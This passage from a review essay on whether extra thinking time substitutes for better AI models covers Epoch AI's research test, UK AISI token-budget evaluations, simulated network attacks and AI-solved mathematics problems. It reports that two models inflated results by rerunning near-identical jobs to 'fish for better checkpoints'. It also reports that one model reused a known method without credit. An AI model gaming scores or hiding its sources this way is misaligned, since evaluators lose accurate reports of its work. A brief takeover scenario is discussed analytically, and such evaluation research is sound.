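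The returns are consistent with this explanation. Thirteen of the 18 portfolios lost money on average after trading costs, and the best earned 2.16% over the year. But these were small, cheap models. The study didn't compare them with larger ones, so it can't show whether there was nothing to find or these models failed to find it. Without that comparison, the result doesn't favour quality over speed.

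### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested models' research ability by asking them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published but the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

The human method, SDPO, comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the reward for each attempt, but a failed program often also produces an error message with clues to what went wrong. SDPO uses these messages to give the model more detailed training. The model acts as its own teacher, using the feedback to work out how its attempt should have gone.

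Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each, worth thousands of dollars, and blocked internet access. The models had to improve on a strong existing method by coming up with ideas, programming them and running experiments. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and Epoch AI lowered the figure to 15% after adjusting for this. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Epoch AI's figure for Fable 5 is 2%, and Owen and Bye count its method as no improvement.

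Both models also used some of their budget to make their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 wrote in its transcript that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the method's average. This is best-of-N sampling with an unreliable verifier, and a larger budget increases the exaggeration. Epoch AI excluded these gains from its figures.

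The test gave each model a single budget, so it doesn't show whether more time would have improved the results. Epoch AI also chose a human project that had succeeded, though many research projects fail. Giving human researchers the same task and budget would help show how far behind the models are.

Results from newer models are also hard to interpret because the models may already know the SDPO method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but its training data probably included the SDPO paper. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" and built its method from a partial reconstruction of the paper's, without acknowledging the source. Owen and Bye think that memory accounts for most of its score. The test therefore can't show whether Astra is a better researcher than Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 also seemed to know the method, but gave up on it after several experiments went badly.

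These results do show that having the right idea wasn't enough. No model matched the original result, not even Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. These models lacked the skills to turn a known idea into a working method, at least within this budget.

More attempts can help in research when each idea is quick to test. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an automated system turned language models' ideas into code, ran it and used the results to search for better ideas. It found a training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. This result isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because beating a standard method is a different goal from matching a particular human advance.

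Choosing a promising idea before running any experiments is harder to test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, for 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed strong preferences. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. A commenter on *TASTE* points out that Fable 5 seems to have used very few tokens and couldn't search the web, while people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The score therefore measures quick judgement and doesn't show whether longer thinking would improve it.

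Some evidence suggests that a better model can succeed at research where others with the same budget fail. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image-recognition network to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could each use up to 100 million tokens, but only Fable 5 beat the existing record. The task gives clear feedback, since a model can time every change it makes, and it offers many small improvements to find, so success there doesn't mean that Fable 5 could invent something like SDPO. But human researchers invented SDPO, so the models' failure to match it reflects their limits or their budget, and a better model could in principle succeed.

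## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with very large token budgets

Epoch AI's research test left open whether more time would have helped. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has studied this question on other long tasks by giving models far more tokens than usual and recording when each success came. AISI's broadest study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), compared three generations of models from each of two developers.

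### Budgets of up to 30 million tokens

The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They worked on 86 Terminal-Bench tasks, 100 software issues from SWE-Bench Pro, 12 FrontierMath problems, 100 hard health conversations from HealthBench, and 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model did ten runs of every task and could submit many answers within a run. The budget per run was 5 million tokens for Humanity's Last Exam, 30 million for SWE-Bench Pro, and 10 million for the other three benchmarks.

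In five of the ten runs, the model received feedback after each submission on whether its answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. In the other five, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In both cases, the model was then prompted to refine the answer or try something different. When the text grew beyond 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued. A run also ended if another language model judged at least three submissions in a row to be the same.

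These budgets count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. On SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers estimate that 250 turns take about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn. A model could use at most 16,000 tokens per turn for thinking, so most of the tokens must have been ones it read, many of them from its own earlier work. The study therefore measures the value of working longer with tools and results more than that of a longer chain of thought.

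McFadyen and colleagues also used data AISI had already collected from two cybersecurity tests, in which models got a signal when they succeeded. One was a set of 71 short exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per run. The other was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, with up to 100 million tokens.

### The cumulative success curve

The researchers plotted the share of runs that had produced a correct answer by the time they had used a given number of tokens, so one set of long runs provided a result for every smaller budget. For example, if three of a model's five runs at a task succeed, after 200,000, 1 million and 6 million tokens, the curve rises to 20%, then 40%, then 60% at those points, and stays at 60%.

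The curve can never fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the model later replaces the right answer with a wrong one. So it can't show the kind of harm from long thinking that Gema and colleagues reported. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, results fell on most tests. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models generally kept a right answer once they had it.

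### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table shows how much scores rose between the largest budget that published evaluations typically use and the largest budget in the study. The figures after ± show how much the gain varied. The last column adjusts for some budgets having grown much more than others.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
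|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench scores rose only slightly because the token budget grew by just 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, they rose more than scores on Humanity's Last Exam. HealthBench shows the clearest plateau, since a budget 625 times the usual one made almost no difference. The models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, as with the factual questions that Zhao and colleagues used, though McFadyen and colleagues say that the grading or the way they ran the models could also explain the result.

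The FrontierMath result is much less certain. The test had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points equals about 1.4 problems, and the variation is nearly as large as the average. The problems are also public, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

Many curves were still rising when the budget ran out, including those of all six models on Terminal-Bench and all ten on the cyber exercises. But the researchers set a low threshold, counting a curve as rising if it was gaining at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. On Terminal-Bench, a curve would have met it if two of 430 runs had succeeded in the second half of the budget.

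AISI's earlier post, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, reports that the success rate on cyber tasks rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. About 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. The average run cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. The post also recommends calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. As the budget grows, this figure first falls because more runs succeed, then rises because more of the money goes to runs that have already gone wrong.

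### Runs that ended before the tokens ran out

On most tests, the models rarely used their whole budget. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. McFadyen and colleagues describe these as unsolved runs, but their table of outcomes counts all runs without feedback, so some may have ended with the model repeating a correct answer. The runs with feedback avoid this problem because a correct answer ended them at once. Among those that never fully succeeded, repetition ended about 86% on FrontierMath and at least 99% on the other two tests.

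On these tests, the models usually stopped producing new answers long before they ran out of tokens. This resembles the traps that Rance and colleagues found, in which a model keeps returning to similar answers. However, the stopping rule makes the plateaus look somewhat firmer than they are, because it ended a run once the model had repeated itself three times, even if a later try might have produced something new. But on Terminal-Bench, where each action produces new information, 39% of the unsuccessful runs with feedback used up the budget.

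Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where allowing resubmission raised the share of questions solved by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. Some of the difference may come from elimination, because a model that knows which answers are wrong can try the remaining plausible ones.

Repeated submissions also seemed to raise HealthBench scores by 14.2 points, but part of this gain may not be real. A language model graded the answers, and its errors had a standard deviation of about 24 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers argue that these errors cancel out because the scores are too high as often as they are too low. That holds for an average, but not when only a run's best score counts. If the errors are independent, the best score among three equally good answers will be about 20 points too high.

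### One long run or ten short ones

The researchers also compared one run that used the whole budget with ten runs that each used a tenth of it, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 65.7% to 72.0% on Terminal-Bench and by 2.8 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On the last three tests, ten short runs overtook one long run only when the total budget was close to the maximum, because with smaller budgets each short run ended before it had got far enough.

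On all five tests, newer models gained less from splitting the token budget across several shorter runs. This is partly because they solved more tasks in a single run, which left less to gain. But that can't explain why GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. This result is weak evidence because there were so few problems, but it fits Liu, Preechakul and colleagues' conjecture that hard mathematics needs serial thinking.

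### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can beat an older one by solving tasks the older one couldn't, by succeeding more often on the same tasks, or by needing fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured all three. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it writes before solving them. The table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest, for tasks of average difficulty:

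| Test | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens written per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber exercises | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | −32%* |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | +7%* |
| HealthBench | +10 | +1* | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Chance could explain the changes marked with an asterisk. Reach grew on all six tests and reliability on five, while efficiency improved clearly on only four. The researchers conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. This conclusion is about how consistent the gains were, because a 25-point rise in reach and a 33% saving in tokens have no common unit. On the cyber exercises, the newest model needed only a quarter as many tokens.

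Greater efficiency is a case of training replacing thinking, because the older model can still solve the task with more tokens. Greater reach is closer to what Vinge meant by a better mind, because the older model failed even with millions of tokens. AISI found a clear example of a difference in reach on The Last Ones. On average, GLM-5.2, an open model, kept pace with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of the 32 steps. It then stalled and didn't get as far as Opus 4.6, even though each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

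The line between reach and reliability is less sharp than the definitions suggest. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each run has only a 26% chance of solving it at least twice in ten runs. If a newer model has a 30% chance on each run, its chance of solving the task at least twice is 85%. The task will then probably count as newly within reach, even though the older model could already solve it occasionally. Some of the growth in reach may therefore be a gap that the older model could close with more attempts.

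### Time horizons at different budgets

AISI has also estimated models' 80% time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the horizon of the best models on short cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14.

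A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens. The token count in these runs grew in proportion to human working time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

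The post's own examples suggest a much steeper rise: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long one and billions for a week-long one. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so even a power of 1.0 implies only 2,400 times as many tokens, while the examples imply about a million times as many. The range of 0.7 to 1.0 is the better guide because it comes from the data, but extending it to tasks that take weeks is risky.

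The horizons also show roughly how many more tokens a weaker model needs to match a stronger one. The horizon of one recent model, weaker than the current best, rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. If it rose smoothly, the model would have matched the best models' 2 hours at about 16 million tokens, six times as many as they used. To match their 14 hours, it would need about 400 million tokens, assuming the same trend continued far beyond the range that AISI tested.

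### Do better models gain more from time?

AISI concludes that newer models benefit disproportionately from extra compute. Whether they do depends partly on whether the benefit is measured in hours or in proportion. With 20 times the tokens, the weaker model in that comparison gained a little over 3 hours and the best models gained 12, but the proportional gains were nearly the same, sixfold and sevenfold. The difference is clearer over a longer period. For models released over the past year, the horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, so newer models must have gained more in proportion as well.

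Outside cybersecurity, the evidence is mixed. McFadyen and colleagues measured how many points each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens, from the point where it first solved 5% of tasks until its score levelled off. On the cyber exercises, the ranking of the ten models by this measure matched their order of release almost perfectly. On Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath the link was weaker, and with six models, chance alone would produce one at least as strong about 7% of the time. On the other three tests there was little or no link.

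A model can also have a steeper curve without making better use of time. Suppose two models have S-shaped curves of the same shape, but the older one needs ten times as many tokens to reach each point. Within the tested range, the newer model may be on the steep part of its curve while the older one is still near the bottom. The older model would then gain just as much, but at larger token budgets. Brown and colleagues found this kind of sideways shift between models of one family when they gave them repeated attempts. Starting the measurement at 5% success reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

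The newer and older models being compared also differ in much more than general ability. Developers may have trained the newer ones on longer tasks, or to keep better track of earlier work. Such training would steepen the curves even if the models were no better at any single step, and it could be one source of the compute extrapolation that Tillman describes. By contrast, among OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which came out together, the smaller Luna gained more from extra effort than the larger Sol on science questions and Terminal-Bench.

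The curves count any correct submission as a success, so they partly measure coverage. AISI's claim is strongest for cyber exercises, where this hardly matters because a successful attack is obvious. For mathematics and general knowledge, the claim remains a plausible guess about models that their developers trained in different ways.

### A network that one model never got through

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the totals as 11 out of 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

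The conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. These conditions applied to every model, so they don't obviously explain why one failed and two succeeded.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models always succeeded, so the newer one could improve only in efficiency. The Astra models do, however, seem able to attack harder targets than Sol. Sol could already sustain a long attack on an easier target, since it nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

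But the result doesn't establish the limit of what Sol can do. Thesis9 reports that AISI acknowledges Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Even if Sol failed a dozen times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as about 22% per run, and at that rate it would eventually succeed with repeated attempts. GPT-6 Astra is also both larger and newer than Sol, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of better training.

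## Open mathematics problems that AI solved in 2026

Mathematics is especially well suited to long searches because programs such as Lean can check proofs exactly, although people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant. In 2026, language models solved many problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. OpenAI published two of the largest advances within a month of each other, and they took vastly different amounts of thinking.

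### The Navier–Stokes search

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, asks whether a smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions can reach infinite speed in a finite time under these equations. In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on it. In the solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up. The quantities that describe the motion grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth.

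OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on September 1 the company set copies of a new internal model to work as agents on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and send messages to others in their group. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that fluids always stay smooth and other groups to prove the opposite.

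Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity (the Euler equations), in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, its coding tool, to gather each group's most useful ideas for new prompts. A group of about 10,000 agents given such prompts found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

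The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. If the successful group accounted for all of this, each agent wrote about 13 million tokens on average and sent a message about every 48,000 tokens. One agent working at the same pace would have needed about a century to write all 130 billion. Because the agents built on each other's results, their search was closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than independent attempts are.

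Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system also relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had found a way to produce infinite speeds by combining infinitely many layers of ordinary flow. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was too rough to satisfy the conditions of the prize. The remaining step was to make it smooth.

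OpenAI had begun training the model on August 28, and it switched the agents to a further-trained version during the 88-hour search. Some of the later progress may therefore have come from a better model rather than longer thinking.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, and the pair had put drafts into Codex. Buckmaster questions whether OpenAI's model benefited from those drafts. OpenAI says that nobody at the company saw the pair's work, but that it can't rule out an indirect benefit from de-identified user data.

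### Hundreds of problems, mostly with one prompt

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so about 9% led to a result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By October 10, 42% had a complete Lean proof, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

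Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports. But a single prompt doesn't mean little thinking, because the prompt only sets the task. The model can then try several approaches, abandon some and check others, and write millions of tokens before it gives an answer. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this into tokens and dollars:

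| | Navier–Stokes search | Average October result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 10,000 | Usually one |
| Tokens written | About 130 billion | 1 to 20 million |
| Cost | Several million dollars | $100 to $1,000 |

An average October result therefore took about as many tokens as a single Navier–Stokes agent wrote, and at most 1/6,500 as many as the whole search. The Navier–Stokes cost is an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, and it is consistent with Willison's (2026) calculation. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* uses GPT-6 Astra's public rates to price the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used on all the problems in the September effort at $15 million. At those rates, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million.

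The October average covers only the problems on which the model got results. If the model also spent three hours on each failure, all 4,000 problems would have taken about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per result. That would be between 4 billion and 80 billion tokens, which is less than OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes. The failures may have taken longer, though, because a model can stop once it finds a proof.

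One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region where they might lie. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which excludes a quarter of that region. OpenAI says this result didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computation.

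Little is public about the ordinary runs. OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, points out that OpenAI didn't say whether the model wrote each proof in one go or used Lean repeatedly. If the model could test partial proofs in Lean, a single run may have contained many checked attempts. Marcus also suggests that OpenAI may have trained the model on large amounts of synthetic data. If this data included proofs that earlier models had found by long search, those models did some of the thinking behind the October results before the runs began.

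The proofs don't show how much they depended on insight. The zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which a patient search might achieve. Another proof shows that no program can always tell whether an equation has a solution in fractions. It avoids having to define the whole numbers within the fractions using a certain kind of formula, which mathematicians had been trying to do. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that the 372 papers contain "clever new ideas". But even a clever idea may have come after thousands of failed ones that don't appear in the finished proof.

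### Was the October model better than earlier ones?

In February 2026, an internal OpenAI model attempted ten research problems with people guiding it. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says at least five of the model's proofs have a high chance of being correct. By October, the newer model usually needed no guidance after the first prompt, though the comparison is rough.

In between, an internal version of GPT-6 Astra solved ten open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. This could be the total for all ten, but Willison (2026) takes it as the cost of each in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Willison adds that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success.

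In a social media post, theHigherGeometer (2026) repeats a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate 2%. If that is true and the October problems were equally hard, a rise from 2% to 9% without a clearly larger budget would be evidence of a better model. However, Leech and colleagues mention a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Such different rates probably depend as much on the choice of problems as on the model.

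### FrontierMath Tier 4

Benchmarks largely avoid this problem because each model gets the same questions. On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, the best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, according to QbitAI. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, so the two sets of questions aren't identical. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, lets models reason and run Python code before they submit a short program that returns the answer, and it doesn't require a proof.

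Larger budgets could explain only part of this rise. In AISI's tests, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised FrontierMath scores by an average of about 12 points. At that rate, going from 5% to 97.6% would take nearly eight tenfold increases in tokens. Even at twice that rate, it would take about four, or 10 billion tokens per problem starting from 1 million. This estimate is crude because the test was small and scores rarely rise in a straight line. But the newer models AISI tested also solved many more problems than the older ones did with the same budget, though the newer models may have seen some of the problems in training.

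Long calculation can still make up for a lack of insight on some problems. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* gives the example of finding where a parabola meets a copy of itself rotated by 60 degrees. A language model can work through the algebra, which leads to a fourth-degree equation. A clever person notices that, because the parabola is symmetrical, rotating it has the same effect as reflecting it across a certain line. They then only need to find where the parabola crosses that line, which is much easier.

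Epoch AI found that Grok 4, a 2025 model, was among the best at solving such problems through laborious calculation. One method takes only modestly more work than the other here, but the gap can grow a lot on slightly harder problems. A model that relies on calculation may therefore keep up on competition questions but need an impractical amount of thinking on research problems.

### What an older model might have done

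Nobody seems to have published a test in which an older model worked on these open problems with the newer model's compute budget. OpenAI describes its internal model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, but reports using Astra only to translate the finished Navier–Stokes proof into Lean. It also hasn't said whether the internal model could have found the proof with 100 agents instead of 10,000. The published cases therefore can't separate the effect of more thinking from that of a better model. They show that a large search by a strong enough model can reach results that experts had not, but they give no reason to think that a much weaker model would have reached them with more time.

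The closest available comparison is with the rival team, Buckmaster and Alpöge. Willison recounts that they worked for almost a year with public models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude, before a breakthrough on August 15. A week later they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can produce infinite speeds when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's agents took about 50 hours to prove this without an outside force. The newer model looks much more capable on this evidence, but two mathematicians guided the older ones, the problems were different, and the mathematicians' token use is unknown.

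The October results are better evidence that the model itself mattered, because their budgets were small. A mathematician could already have paid for three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and Quanta reports that language models had been producing proofs in many areas of mathematics since the start of the summer. If three hours with an older model had been enough, people would probably have solved more of the 372 problems before October. But perhaps nobody had given an older model three hours on most of them.

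A direct test on the October problems would be affordable. If an older model needed 14 times as many tokens, as the less-trained models did in Ruiloba Portilla's data, and tokens cost the same, each problem would cost $1,400 to $14,000, and 100 problems would cost at most $1.4 million. The experimenter would have to block internet access so the model couldn't look up the published proofs. The 100 problems should come from the full list of 4,000, because choosing only from those the newer model had solved would favour the newer model.

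## Substitutes, complements or separate abilities: how researchers read the results

Researchers who accept the same measurements still draw different conclusions. Some ask what a finished model can do with more time to think, while others ask what a developer can do with the results of that thinking, including training a better model on them.

### Thinking counted as training

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, treats thinking and training as rough substitutes. Drawing on Villalobos and Atkinson's survey, Ord estimates that multiplying test-time compute by 10 can improve performance as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 3 to 10. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times as much test-time compute might then perform like one trained with 10²⁷. The smaller model still would not face the extra duties that the EU's AI Act places on models trained with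 at least 10²⁵ operations.

The example assumes that the exchange rate holds over four orders of magnitude. At the bottom of Ord's range, the model would perform like one trained with 10²⁶ operations, and at the top like one trained with 10²⁸. Ord accepts that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, but thinks companies are finding ways to go further. One sign is that o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. But o3 was a later model with different training, so its scores don't show what o1-mini would have done with the extra compute.

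If progress does come mainly from thinking, Ord expects the first systems that match human experts to be fewer and more expensive than people had assumed. After training a model, a company can use the same chips to run copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much thinking, the company can run only 1% as many. The copies may also be slow. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI systems work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. A system that had to think 100 times longer to reach human quality would lose all of that advantage.

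This conclusion is less likely to hold as computation gets cheaper. If the cost of computation falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a hundredfold cost disadvantage disappears in just over three years.

### How many minds can run at once

Ryan Kidd's *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* starts from a scenario by the writer Holden Karnofsky, in which human-level AI systems defeat humanity through speed and coordination without being smarter than people. Karnofsky argued that the computing power used to create the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If each copy needs 1,000 times as much computing power because it thinks longer, only several hundred thousand could run. Kidd is therefore less concerned about speed and collective superintelligence, at least in the first generation, and slightly more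 concerned about quality superintelligence.

When Kidd wrote, o3 at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per ARC-AGI puzzle. But Kidd says costs were falling about tenfold a year, which would bring the price to $3 in three years. A group of agents also doesn't need millions of members to be useful, since OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search used about 10,000. High costs limit how much work AI systems can do across the economy, but a company can still afford a large group for one important problem.

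The case for worrying more about quality is weaker. If thinking takes a lot of compute, that makes large numbers of fast minds less likely without making a much smarter mind more likely. It may only change which is developed first.

### Time and ability in people

In an online debate about reasoning models, one commenter argued by analogy with people that if a capable person can solve a problem in a month, a less capable person who has failed for 20 years probably won't succeed in 40. If a person thinks at one token per second for eight hours a day, 20 years of thinking comes to about 200 million tokens. A model writing 100 tokens per second around the clock would produce that many in less than a month. On this view, a model that can solve a hard problem at all will probably solve it faster than a person would.

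Another commenter objected that doubling the time is the wrong test, because performance tends to rise with the logarithm of thinking time. A better test would be whether someone who fails after 100 months could succeed after 10,000, but nobody can run it because 10,000 months is more than 800 years.

A third commenter thought that time explains more of human genius than people realize. The greatest thinkers tend to be both very intelligent and very persistent, so people can easily credit intelligence for results that came from persistence. Human brains are roughly the same size, so even the smartest person is unlikely to have twice the average person's raw computing power. The time people spend on a problem varies far more. An 80,000-hour career is 40,000 times as long as a two-hour attempt.

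But similar brain size also supports the opposite conclusion. If two people with similar brains work equally long on a problem and only one solves it, neither computing power nor time explains the difference. How the brain uses them must matter, which is close to what Bostrom meant by quality. Biographies can't separate ability from persistence because the two usually go together. Experiments on language models can, since a researcher can change the token budget without changing the parameters.

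### Turning long thinking into quick ability

A commenter on Kidd's post compares extra thinking to a stimulant because it raises a model's score immediately but soon stops helping. After that, the model has to become smarter to search in better places. On this view, thinking and training are complements. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from extra compute supports this, but Luna's larger gains from effort are evidence against it.

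However, the commenter mainly argues that any problem a reasoning model eventually solves can help train the next model, once someone has removed the dead ends from the solution.

Ord describes this as a loop with two steps. The first, amplification, gives a model a lot of time, through long reasoning, search or repeated attempts, so that it produces better answers than it could give quickly. The second, distillation, trains a model to produce those answers with less thinking. The developer then repeats amplification with the improved model, which produces still better answers for the next round of training.

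Suppose a model solves one kind of problem in 1% of attempts and a harder kind in 0.01%. With 100 attempts per problem, it will solve about 63% of the easier kind and 1% of the harder kind. If training on those solutions raises its success rate on the harder kind to 1% per attempt, it will solve about 63% of those too with another 100 attempts per problem.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started by playing the board game Go at random. By Ord's calculation, it repeated this loop about 1,160 times in 40 days. It ended with a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Its network alone, choosing moves without search, reached 3,055, about the level of a professional.

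But long thinking was still valuable at the end of training. The network was rated 2,130 points lower without search, which under the standard rating formula means it would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. Training had stopped bringing its quick choices meaningfully closer to the ones it made with search. AlphaGo Zero had therefore learned to do quickly much of what once required long thinking, but not all of it.

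DeepSeek's R1-Distill models show part of the same process in language models. A small Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning scored far higher on AIME than an ordinary one, even when the ordinary one used search. But the training taught the small model to write long reasoning like R1's rather than to reach the same answers with less thinking. It also scored lower than R1 when it didn't use search. The process can continue only if each new model does better with long thinking than the model that taught it.

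Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is a closer match, because the model learns from its own successful attempts. But in Yue and colleagues' experiment, it made the model more reliable without giving the next round of training harder problems to learn from. Abdulsalam and colleagues' small model did come to solve problems it previously couldn't, though in an artificial language.

Ord lists several ways the loop could fail. It might level off early, need a larger model each time, take too long per round or require years of engineering. Writing in October 2025, Ord added that no lab had been seen to make it work for language models. Results from earlier sections suggest some more specific limits:

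- **Checking.** If a verifier lets wrong answers through, the next model learns from them. Where no program can check the work, a developer could have a model write, revise and rate many essays, but the ratings would then determine what the next model learns.
- **Missing facts.** If thinking can't supply a fact, training on the results of that thinking can't add it either.
- **Long calculations.** If some serial problems require written steps, as Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems suggest, distillation might shorten those steps but couldn't remove them all.

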